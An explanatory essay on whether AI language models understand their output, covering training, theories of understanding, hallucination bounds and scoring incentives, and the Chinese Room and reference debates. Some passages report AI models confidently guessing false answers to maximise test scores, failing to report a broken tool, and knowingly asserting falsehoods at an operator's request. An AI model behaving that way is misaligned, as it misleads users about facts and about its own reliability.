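# Whether AI language models understand what they write, and what standards their writing should meet

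## What does it mean to ask whether an AI understands something?

Language models are computer programs that produce text. People use systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to answer questions, draft reports and explain subjects from tax law to heart disease, and the results often read as though a person had written them. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these models now converse on virtually any topic and reliably pass short Turing tests, in which a judge has to tell machine from person by exchanging messages. Descartes thought such open-ended conversation was impossible for a machine. He wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* that a machine might imitate speech but could never give a fitting answer to whatever anyone said to it.

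Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether AI language models understand what they write. They disagree partly over facts about the models and partly because they use the word "understand" to mean different things.

### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each with a number. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns them into 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). As this example shows, a token need not mean anything by itself. The network then converts each number into a vector, a long list of values, and uses a mechanism called attention to adjust that vector layer by layer based on the other tokens. The vector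 for "bat" may start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the traces of the animal if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

At the end of this process, every token in the vocabulary has a probability of coming next, given all the tokens so far: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should have a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token each time or draw at random among the likely ones. The same question can get different answers because of this random draw.

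The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each token in a body of text and code, often trillions of tokens long, from the tokens before it. An algorithm compares the predictions with the actual text and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the correct token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

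Post-training makes a pretrained network usable. Developers first train it further on examples of good responses. People then compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as a reward. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, explain that where a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has to compile, the check can supply the reward directly. These later stages change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing them as a removable filter over a neutral core. This general approach is still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the announcement of one of the year's leading models, credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

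Many current systems also generate intermediate text that works through a problem before they answer, and this text becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Researchers first got models to do this through prompting alone. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that one model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 16% to 47% once the prompt included examples with the steps written out. Developers have since trained models to produce such steps unprompted.

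Tools extend the system further. When the model's output contains a request, such as to search the web or run a calculation, a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. Lin cites GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot understand anything because it only predicts tokens. The inference leaves out post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped the network for a complete description of what the network does. But rejecting it is not evidence that a model does understand. In the same survey, Millière and Buckner note that superficial changes to the phrasing of a task can make a model's performance collapse, which is not what one would expect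 from a system that has grasped the task.

### Fluent, true, checked, known, understood

The sentence "With no air in the way, a dropped stone falls about 30.6 metres in 2.5 seconds" is fluent, which a reader can tell from the page. Whether it is true depends on how stones fall, not on how well it is worded. It has been checked if a person or program has timed a fall, redone the arithmetic or consulted a reliable source. Many true sentences have never been checked, and a careless check can miss a false one.

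Knowledge and understanding belong to whoever asserts a sentence. Suppose a pupil writes that a dropped stone falls four times as far in twice the time. Roughly, the pupil knows this if it is true, the pupil believes it, and the belief is not true merely by luck (philosophers dispute the exact conditions). Reading it in a good textbook is enough to know it. To understand it, the pupil has to see that the distance quadruples because the stone keeps gaining speed as it falls.

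Philosophers often describe understanding as seeing how things are connected. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the opposite example of car mechanics who understand engines, and so can make sense of one they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. The philosopher James Woodward ties this kind of understanding to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions, and *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) applies that test to AI.

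Understanding also comes in degrees, whereas philosophers typically treat knowledge as something one has or lacks. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives the example of a child who explains that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going around it. That counts as understanding why the Earth orbits the Sun in a classroom, but not in an astrophysics seminar, where the standard is higher.

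*Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge, and that luck can prevent someone from understanding just as it can prevent them from knowing. Jonathan Kvanvig disagrees. In his test case, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads a history book full of errors about the Comanche, but their dyslexia happens to turn every error into a truth. Kvanvig holds that this reader could come to understand the subject. Critics, including Duncan Pritchard, reply that a person must acquire their grasp of a subject in the right kind of way. This dispute matters for language models because they acquire their grasp of a subject, if they have any, in a very unusual way.

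Another dispute is over whether understanding has to be accurate. Nobody can know something false, but Catherine Elgin argues that people can understand a subject through central beliefs that are false. Copernicus wrongly thought the Earth's orbit was a circle, yet his theory was a clear advance in understanding on Ptolemy's. Linda Zagzebski makes a similar point about the standard figure for the rate at which objects fall in a vacuum. The figure is not strictly true, because it ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, but for most purposes it serves human understanding better than the far more complicated truth. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard replies that scientists who use an idealisation can accept it as a useful fiction without believing it, so they need not hold any false beliefs. People also withdraw claims to understanding when they turn out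 to have been wrong, as students do after a bad grade. *Explicating objectual understanding* offers a workable middle course, in which how well a person understands something depends partly on how well their theory fits the facts, and also on how well they can use it and how well justified their commitment to it is.

### Does S understand T?

Chen and colleagues propose that any claim about machine understanding should specify both terms in the question "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is what it may or may not understand. Both are easy to leave vague. The framework sorts systems into four levels.

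| Level | What S is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base system | A technique or type of network, before training | Do language models understand language? |
| Trained system | A particular model with its weights fixed | Does GPT-4 understand English? |
| Embedded system | A trained model with access to tools, the web or a person's guidance | Does GPT-4 understand logic problems when a person prompts it step by step? |
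| Distributed system | The model and its resources as one unit | Do GPT-4 and that person, together, understand logic problems? |

The last two levels can describe the same set-up but differ over what to credit with understanding. This distinction matters in practice. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a follow-up trial using the same cases, the clinician and AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then combined their assessments. Clinicians' accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. These figures measure performance, but anyone who concludes from them that "GPT-4 understands diagnosis"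 has to specify which of these arrangements they mean. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) goes further and rejects the assumption that a system's understanding of a subject must be located in one place. It compares such a system to a relay of jury panels that leave notes for one another on a shared table, so that the verdict does not express any single panel's understanding.

We also need to specify what the AI is supposed to understand. "Language" could mean word meanings or English syntax. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) distinguishes two questions: whether a language model understands human language, and whether that gives it an understanding of the world the language describes. It holds that the two need different kinds of evidence.

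Accounts differ on what "understands" means. On a **model-based** account, a system understands something if it has the right internal representations or procedures. On an **ability-based** account, it understands something if it can do the right things. Either account can include further requirements. An **etiological** requirement is that the representation or ability has the right causal history, one that traces back to the thing understood. A **phenomenological** requirement is that the system has conscious experience, because, for instance, nobody fully understands grief, on this view, without having felt something like it.

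### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

To show why the choice matters, Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed falls, for 1 second, 2 seconds and so on, and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the real falls in the table.

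If we ask both programs about 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION computes ½ × 9.8 × 2.5² = 4.9 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres. Adding a row for 2.5 seconds would let LOOK-UP answer that question, but it still couldn't answer one about 2.6 seconds.

A model-based account favours EQUATION, and the seven-point deficit does not count against it. The formula represents how distance depends on time and gravity. If gravity is changed to the Moon's weaker value, about 1.6 m/s², the answer for 2.5 seconds drops to 5 metres. The table has no gravity value to change. The weakness of this account is that an internal representation may not affect behaviour. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person kept misapplying it, most of us would hesitate to say that they understood it.

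An ability-based account could favour either LOOK-UP or EQUATION, depending on which ability counts. LOOK-UP understands falling objects better if the ability is scoring well on that one test, but EQUATION does if it is handling new cases. AI researchers lean towards the second reading, since they deliberately test models on cases unlike the training data. But someone still has to decide how wide a range of cases a run of correct answers is evidence for. EQUATION takes only a time as input, so it gives 30.6 metres for both a cannonball and a feather. A physics student who uses the same formula knows that it leaves out the air, and Pritchard's defence of idealisations relies on that knowledge. EQUATION contains no such caveat, so its successes support a claim to understand objects falling in a vacuum much more than a claim to understand falling objects in general.

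If understanding also depends on a system's causal history, LOOK-UP has a stronger claim to it. If its entries are real measurements, they connect it directly to particular falls on Earth, including the effects of air resistance, but not to anything as general as gravity. The example doesn't include EQUATION's history. Its formula fits real falls well enough to suggest that measurements shaped it at some point, but someone who imagines a different origin may judge it differently.

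Requiring that understanding involve felt experience doesn't readily settle the question, since nobody supposes that either program feels anything. The closest comparison is the Chinese Room, John Searle's story of a person who answers messages in Chinese by following a rulebook.

### What counts as understanding, and what is only evidence of it

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on every fact above about the two programs. Dr Benchmark thinks doing well on tests is at least part of understanding, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode thinks test performance is only indirect evidence of what is inside a program, and ranks EQUATION higher. More testing will not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the tests are for.

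Some real disagreements follow the same pattern. Lin says that current language models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning roughly that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but that they lack embodied, experiential understanding. Someone who asks only about abilities will conclude from this that the models understand, while someone who requires experience will conclude that they don't.

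The framework's makers acknowledge that it does not choose between the accounts, and they suggest letting the AI's purpose decide. Abilities matter most for a tool, internal models matter most for an AI that scientists study to learn from it, and history and experience matter more for a companion or therapist. This advice is sensible but will not end every argument. People who agree on all the facts about an AI psychiatrist could still disagree about whether to let it prescribe drugs, because they differ on what "understands" should require.

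The framework does rule out inferring understanding from a score without explaining what connects them. When a law graduate passes the bar exam, examiners take the result as evidence of qualities the exam did not test directly, such as relevant experience and the ability to handle unfamiliar cases, which in people tend to accompany a passing score. GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the same exam with no experience of legal practice, and its score does not show whether it could handle unfamiliar cases.

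## Why do language models state false things fluently?

A model that passes a bar exam can still get a simple fact wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-source model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call this error a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact.

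The three answers were correct in form. Spelling, grammar and date formats follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a network can learn them and apply them to new sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out Kalai's from a million other people's. If the date wasn't in its training text, the model can still write a day and a month, but it has no basis for choosing the right ones.

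### The floor that pretraining sets

Kalai and colleagues argue that generating only valid statements, meaning ones without errors, should be at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. To generate only valid statements, a system would in effect have to answer "Is this valid?" about everything it might write.

To make this exact, they turn a pretrained model into a classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if the model gives that statement a probability above a threshold, and otherwise rejects it. Half the test items come from the training text, which the proof assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random. The result is

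err ≥ 2 · err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is erroneous.
- err_IIV (for "Is it valid?") is the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and erroneous. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap between how often the training text lands above the threshold and how often the model's output does.

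The last term measures calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Weather forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. δ is a weaker check than this because it uses only one threshold.

The proof starts from the classifier's error rate. Because half the test items are valid and half are errors, twice that rate equals the fraction of errors the classifier accepts plus the fraction of training text it rejects. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all errors. Each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than a tenth of what the model generates. Now suppose it rejects a tenth of the training text. If δ is zero, a tenth of the model's output must also fall at or below the threshold. At most |V| valid statements fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so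 they account for very little of that tenth and the rest must be errors.

A birthday question with a fixed date format has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid to wrong responses, is about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of the items wrong, a calibrated model must err at least about 19.5% of the time, which is twice the classifier's error rate minus that ratio.

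A related result estimates a pretrained model's minimum error rate on arbitrary facts from the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of a sample that had turned up only once. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear only in an obituary. Many birthdays that appear only once suggest that many more are missing altogether, and the model can only guess those. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Kalai and Vempala, had already shown that a calibrated model must hallucinate on arbitrary facts, and the later paper extends this to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know".

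The exact bound is slightly lower than 20%. It subtracts δ, 2/364 for the two valid responses, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for chance variation in a training set of N examples. With a billion examples, the last two terms total about one percentage point, so a calibrated model's error rate is at least about 19%. The bound can't be much higher, because Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can be built with an error rate close to it.

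Pretraining tends to make δ small. If raising or lowering the probability of everything above the threshold would improve the model's predictions, training is incomplete. But a badly calibrated model's error rate can fall below the floor. For example, a program that answers only from a table or with a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. LOOK-UP, the table of observed falls, was close to such a program.

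Some errors have causes other than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. Its tokenizer splits the word into "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hides most of the individual letters from the model. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. Models also copy errors from their training text.

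### Why post-training can preserve guessing

Developers could use post-training to teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A student taking an exam marked this way should guess rather than leave a blank, and the same strategy gives a model its best expected score.

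Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first answers "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets 6 right and 24 wrong. Tests usually count only correct answers, so the second model scores higher, 76 to 70. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined are marked this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

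This is a sound argument about incentives, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing is due to the way tests are marked. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which post-training reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The best evidence that post-training can also do harm comes from charts that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

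"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the scoring rule in the question. Each question would include a confidence target t and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

For a target of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), which simplifies to 4p − 3. This is positive only when p is greater than 0.75. The same calculation works for any target:

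| Target t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual marking) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a 3-point penalty, the cautious model in the example above still scores 70, while the guesser drops to 76 − 72 = 4.

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want penalties in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test will have little effect if every other test rewards guessing. They also want each test to state its confidence target openly. One model can then do best at every target by answering more freely when the target is low, but no model could adjust its caution to a hidden penalty. The scheme still treats all errors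 alike, so a wrong birthday loses as many points as a wrong drug dose unless whoever sets the test chooses different targets for them.

### How often current models get facts wrong

One prominent test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, already takes points off for errors. It measures how well models recall facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining carries no penalty, which amounts to a confidence target of 0.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and decline or only partly answer the remaining 9%. Scores have risen steeply since November 2025, when the leading models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025), even though the current version leaves out questions that had become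 too easy.

The same test has a separate "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. The figures above imply a rate of more than half for Fable 5.2, roughly 12 out of 21. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the share of correct answers.

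Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory. It gives more correct answers, so it would score higher under the usual marking, but it also gives more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company announced hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It changed these to 2% and 9.4% within hours and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI had published barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

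OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the company reruns ChatGPT conversations where users had flagged a factual error. OpenAI counts any response containing an error as a hallucination, and separately measures whether the model repeats the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than Sol on both measures. OpenAI warns that error rates should be much higher in this test than in everyday use, because it chose difficult conversations.

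Models make fewer errors when they can search the web. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post about an OpenAI model from last December, gives the model's average hallucination rate as 10.9% and reports a lower rate with browsing on. Error rates also depend on whether one counts claims or whole responses. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both. For o3, 12.7% of individual claims were incorrect, but 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For the later GPT-5 with reasoning, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The response rate is more useful to someone reading whole answers, because a long answer has more chances to go wrong.

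Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the usual marking still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing. The Astra system card includes a test of a similar situation, in which a model gets a task that needs searching but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if it doesn't report the fault in its final message. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

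None of these tests measures calibration directly, because they record only whether a model answered and whether it was right, not how confident it was each time.

### Are false statements "bullshit"?

Some philosophers object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, is more accurate. Bullshitters don't care what the truth is, unlike liars, who have to keep track of it to hide it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a visiting politician who says that a town's people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is true.

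Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it has some, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing, human-like text. On their view, even a model's correct answers are bullshit, because good bullshit is often partly true and so accuracy does not rule it out.

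*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* calls ChatGPT's output "soft" bullshit, which needs no intention to mislead. A rock has no concern for truth either, but the paper argues that ChatGPT is different because it produces sentences that look like assertions, and its design makes them persuasive. The paper also recounts the suggestion that ChatGPT may produce "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about what the speaker is trying to do. That claim is more contentious because it depends on treating the imitation of a human speaker as something like an intention.

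*When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* argues that accusing language models of bullshit is a category mistake, because Frankfurt was describing agents who can know and care about things, and language models are not such agents. Fisher shares some of this worry, since something without a mind may be unable to be indifferent or even to say anything. Fisher therefore defines "mindless bullshitting" by what a system does, as responding to a factual question without having assessed whether the response is true or false.

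On this definition, a model can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an event Fisher had no reason to think had happened. ChatGPT described a garden party in the summer of 1992 and Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. A month later it answered the same question by saying there was no record of such an incident, though other users could still get the invented story. Fisher concludes that a system is no longer bullshitting if it checks its output against outside sources or passes a calculation to dedicated software. This condition is weak because the sources don't have to be good, so a model could meet it and still be wrong most of the time.

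*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends the charge by looking at training instead of intentions. It argues that any process that rewards statements for seeming convincing, regardless of their accuracy, produces "bullshit without bullshitter". This makes the charge easier to test, because it depends on what training rewards. Ratings from people who can't check an answer may well reward confidence and polish. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) builds an index of indifference to truth, compares models before and after training on human ratings, and presents the results as evidence of indifference in Frankfurt's sense.

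Other rewards depend on accuracy. When a program checks a sum or runs code, a wrong answer gets no reward, however persuasive it is. Even the marking that Kalai and colleagues criticise rewards true answers over false ones, but its fault is that it treats a false answer as no worse than no answer. A model marked this way resembles a standard example of a bullshitter, the student who hasn't done the reading and bluffs through the exam, but better marking can change that student's behaviour.

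There is also evidence that models carry information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which a model's internal activity, or its answers to questions about its own answers, helped predict whether it was right. Inconsistent answers to related questions are another sign that a model may be wrong. But this information doesn't always affect what the model writes, as the three birthdays show.

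Some false statements don't fit Frankfurt's description of bullshit. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when an operator tells it to assert something it knows to be false and it judges the harm to be low. If Anthropic is right about what the model knows, this is much closer to lying than to bullshit.

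## Can words learned from text mean anything to the system that writes them?

When DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Adam Kalai's birthday, it got the date wrong only if its words were about Kalai, because text that isn't about anything can't be false. Most people who use language models assume that the models' words have their ordinary meanings, but some philosophers and linguists argue that the words have no meaning.

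Whether a model's sentence means anything is a separate question from whether the model understands it. The words "strawberry" and "Napoleon" help show the difference. Most people who write about strawberries have eaten one, but a model trained only on text has not. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, so both people and models know him only through what others left behind.

### The Chinese Room

In 1980 John Searle argued against the claim that a computer understands things just because it runs the right program. His main example was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories, including questions about things the stories left out. Given a story about a man who gets a burnt hamburger in a restaurant and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it.

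Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. Using the rules, he identifies the characters that come in by shape alone and looks up which ones to hand out in response. He doesn't know that the papers coming in contain a story and questions about it, or that the papers he hands out are answers. With good enough rules, his answers would match a native speaker's, but he would understand nothing of the story, though he would understand one in English.

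In later work Searle set the argument out in steps:

1. A program works on symbols according to their form, not their meaning.
2. Minds have contents, in that thoughts are about things.
3. Working on symbols according to their form is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

The argument depends on step 3, which the Chinese room is meant to support. The thought experiment also applies to a language model, even though the model multiplies vectors instead of matching characters, because Searle could do the multiplications on paper, given enough time, and still not understand Chinese.

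According to the systems reply, Searle is only part of a larger system that understands Chinese as a whole. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing he contains does either. But someone who memorised a chess program as bare arithmetic could beat a grandmaster without knowing how a bishop moves, so that person's grasp of chess wouldn't explain the wins. Defenders of the systems reply similarly attribute the understanding of Chinese to the program Searle runs rather than to Searle himself. Their view fits naturally with an ability-based account of understanding. Searle would respond that the chess program doesn't understand chess either.

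The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that symbols alone are not enough, and he denied that adding the robot produces understanding. If he sat inside the robot, the camera's signals would reach him as more Chinese characters. Some of the characters he handed out might make an arm pick up a strawberry, but he wouldn't know. This argument is convincing if understanding has to be something the man inside could notice, but less so to someone who thinks a symbol is about strawberries because of how it is connected to them, since that connection exists whether or not he notices it.

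Searle repeatedly stressed that language is public and conventional, as Krzanowski (2025) points out in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*. Searle did not think that meaning exists only inside heads. The characters that come out of the room are good Chinese, and people outside can learn from them what happened in the story.

### A dictionary and an octopus

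Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, from 1990, concerns what a system's symbols mean, whether or not the system understands them. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered lost scripts, because they know what sorts of things people write about. A learner with no first language could only go from one unfamiliar word to another, such as from the word for "strawberry" to the words for "red" and "fruit", without connecting any of them to the things they refer to.

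Harnad's argument assumes that relations among symbols cannot by themselves connect any symbol to a thing in the world. He proposed using neural networks to connect basic symbols to what the senses pick up. A system whose symbols for "horse" and "stripes" were grounded this way could then learn "zebra" from a description. Language models are neural networks, but a text-only model has no senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Harnad's worry therefore also applies to the vectors inside these models.

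In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models. *Understanding AI* (Lyre, 2024) calls it a variant of the Chinese Room. They imagine two people who live alone on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows nothing of life on land taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It gets by in small talk, but it can't help when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks.

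Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate with them. They assume that nobody can learn this relation from words alone, however many they see. The fact that a current language model would give sensible advice about the bear doesn't refute them, because its training text includes a great deal about bears and sticks, while the islanders' messages may have included nothing about them. Lyre's more relevant objection is that large amounts of text mirror the world to some extent. For example, people write that strawberries bruise easily because they do. There is therefore more to learn from text than which words go together.

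### Reference inherited from other people

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) ask whether the word "Napoleon" refers to Napoleon when a model writes it. Their question is narrower than Bender and Koller's because they leave aside whether a model can learn what the word refers to.

They compare ants that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while crawling through sand with Luke, a student in a logic class who sends the same words in a text message. Luke has just read them in an article that is his only source on the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants haven't said anything. Luke never met Peano, and the one thing he believes about him is actually true of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he got it from people whose use of it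 traces back to Peano.

This is an externalist theory of reference, meaning that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed such theories in the 1970s for ordinary nouns as well as names. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they rely on people who can.

The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind. "Napoleon" traces back through historians, newspapers and letters to a man, and "strawberry" to a fruit that people grew and ate. If a model inherits these connections as Luke does, it can refer to strawberries without ever having tasted one. On this view, Harnad's premise may be true of bare symbols, but a model's inputs are words that are already connected to things. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models inherit reference,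 which they think depends on whether a model counts as part of the community that uses the word.

Whether a model's words refer to anything may also depend on intentions. Kripke held that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be minimal, since small children use names without being able to say anything about speech communities. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have this intention. Millière and Buckner describe two attempts to explain reference without it. Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention, because developers build the model to continue past patterns of use. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to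 pass reference on.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take externalism further. They think philosophers have built too much human psychology into it, and propose that a system's word can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information the system received in training. For "Napoleon", that would usually be Bonaparte. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that many people can share a name. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has stored under "Muhammad", the proposal implies that a message telling another Muhammad his credit score is about the boxer. This problem is serious if a model has a single internal state for each name, but much less so if the state changes with the surrounding text.

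New names are harder to explain, because they have no history of use for the model to inherit. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald describe a task in which GPT-4 had to rename a real historical figure and give facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald take this as a sign that the model intended it to. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, disagree, arguing that the same description would still be about Robespierre if a friend wrote it while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras.

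### A word's place among other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning from its role, the way it connects to other concepts, rather than from an object it refers to. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although there are none, and "justice" although nobody can point to it. Text is full of evidence about such roles. A model can learn from it that strawberries are fruit, that they turn red as they ripen and that someone allergic to them should avoid the jam. On this view, the model has learned much of what "strawberry" means. The view also fits the idea that understanding means grasping how things are connected.

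But a word's role may not determine what it is about. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is a different chemical. Before anyone on either planet knew any chemistry, "water" would have played the same role in people's thinking on both but referred to different liquids. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about models. If a community's language had the same syntax as English but very different meanings, a model trained on its texts would plausibly end up with exactly the same weights as one trained on English texts.

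That case is harder to imagine than it sounds. If "strawberry" meant gravel, people would stop writing that strawberries go well with cream, unless the meanings of many other words had shifted to match. The case also doesn't count against inherited reference, because the two models' words would have different histories. But it does suggest that roles can't determine reference without something outside the text. Millière and Buckner add that on a role theory, changing one part of the network may change the meaning of every word in it. They also think it unclear whether correlations between tokens count as the inferences the theory relies on.

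### Internal states that track the world

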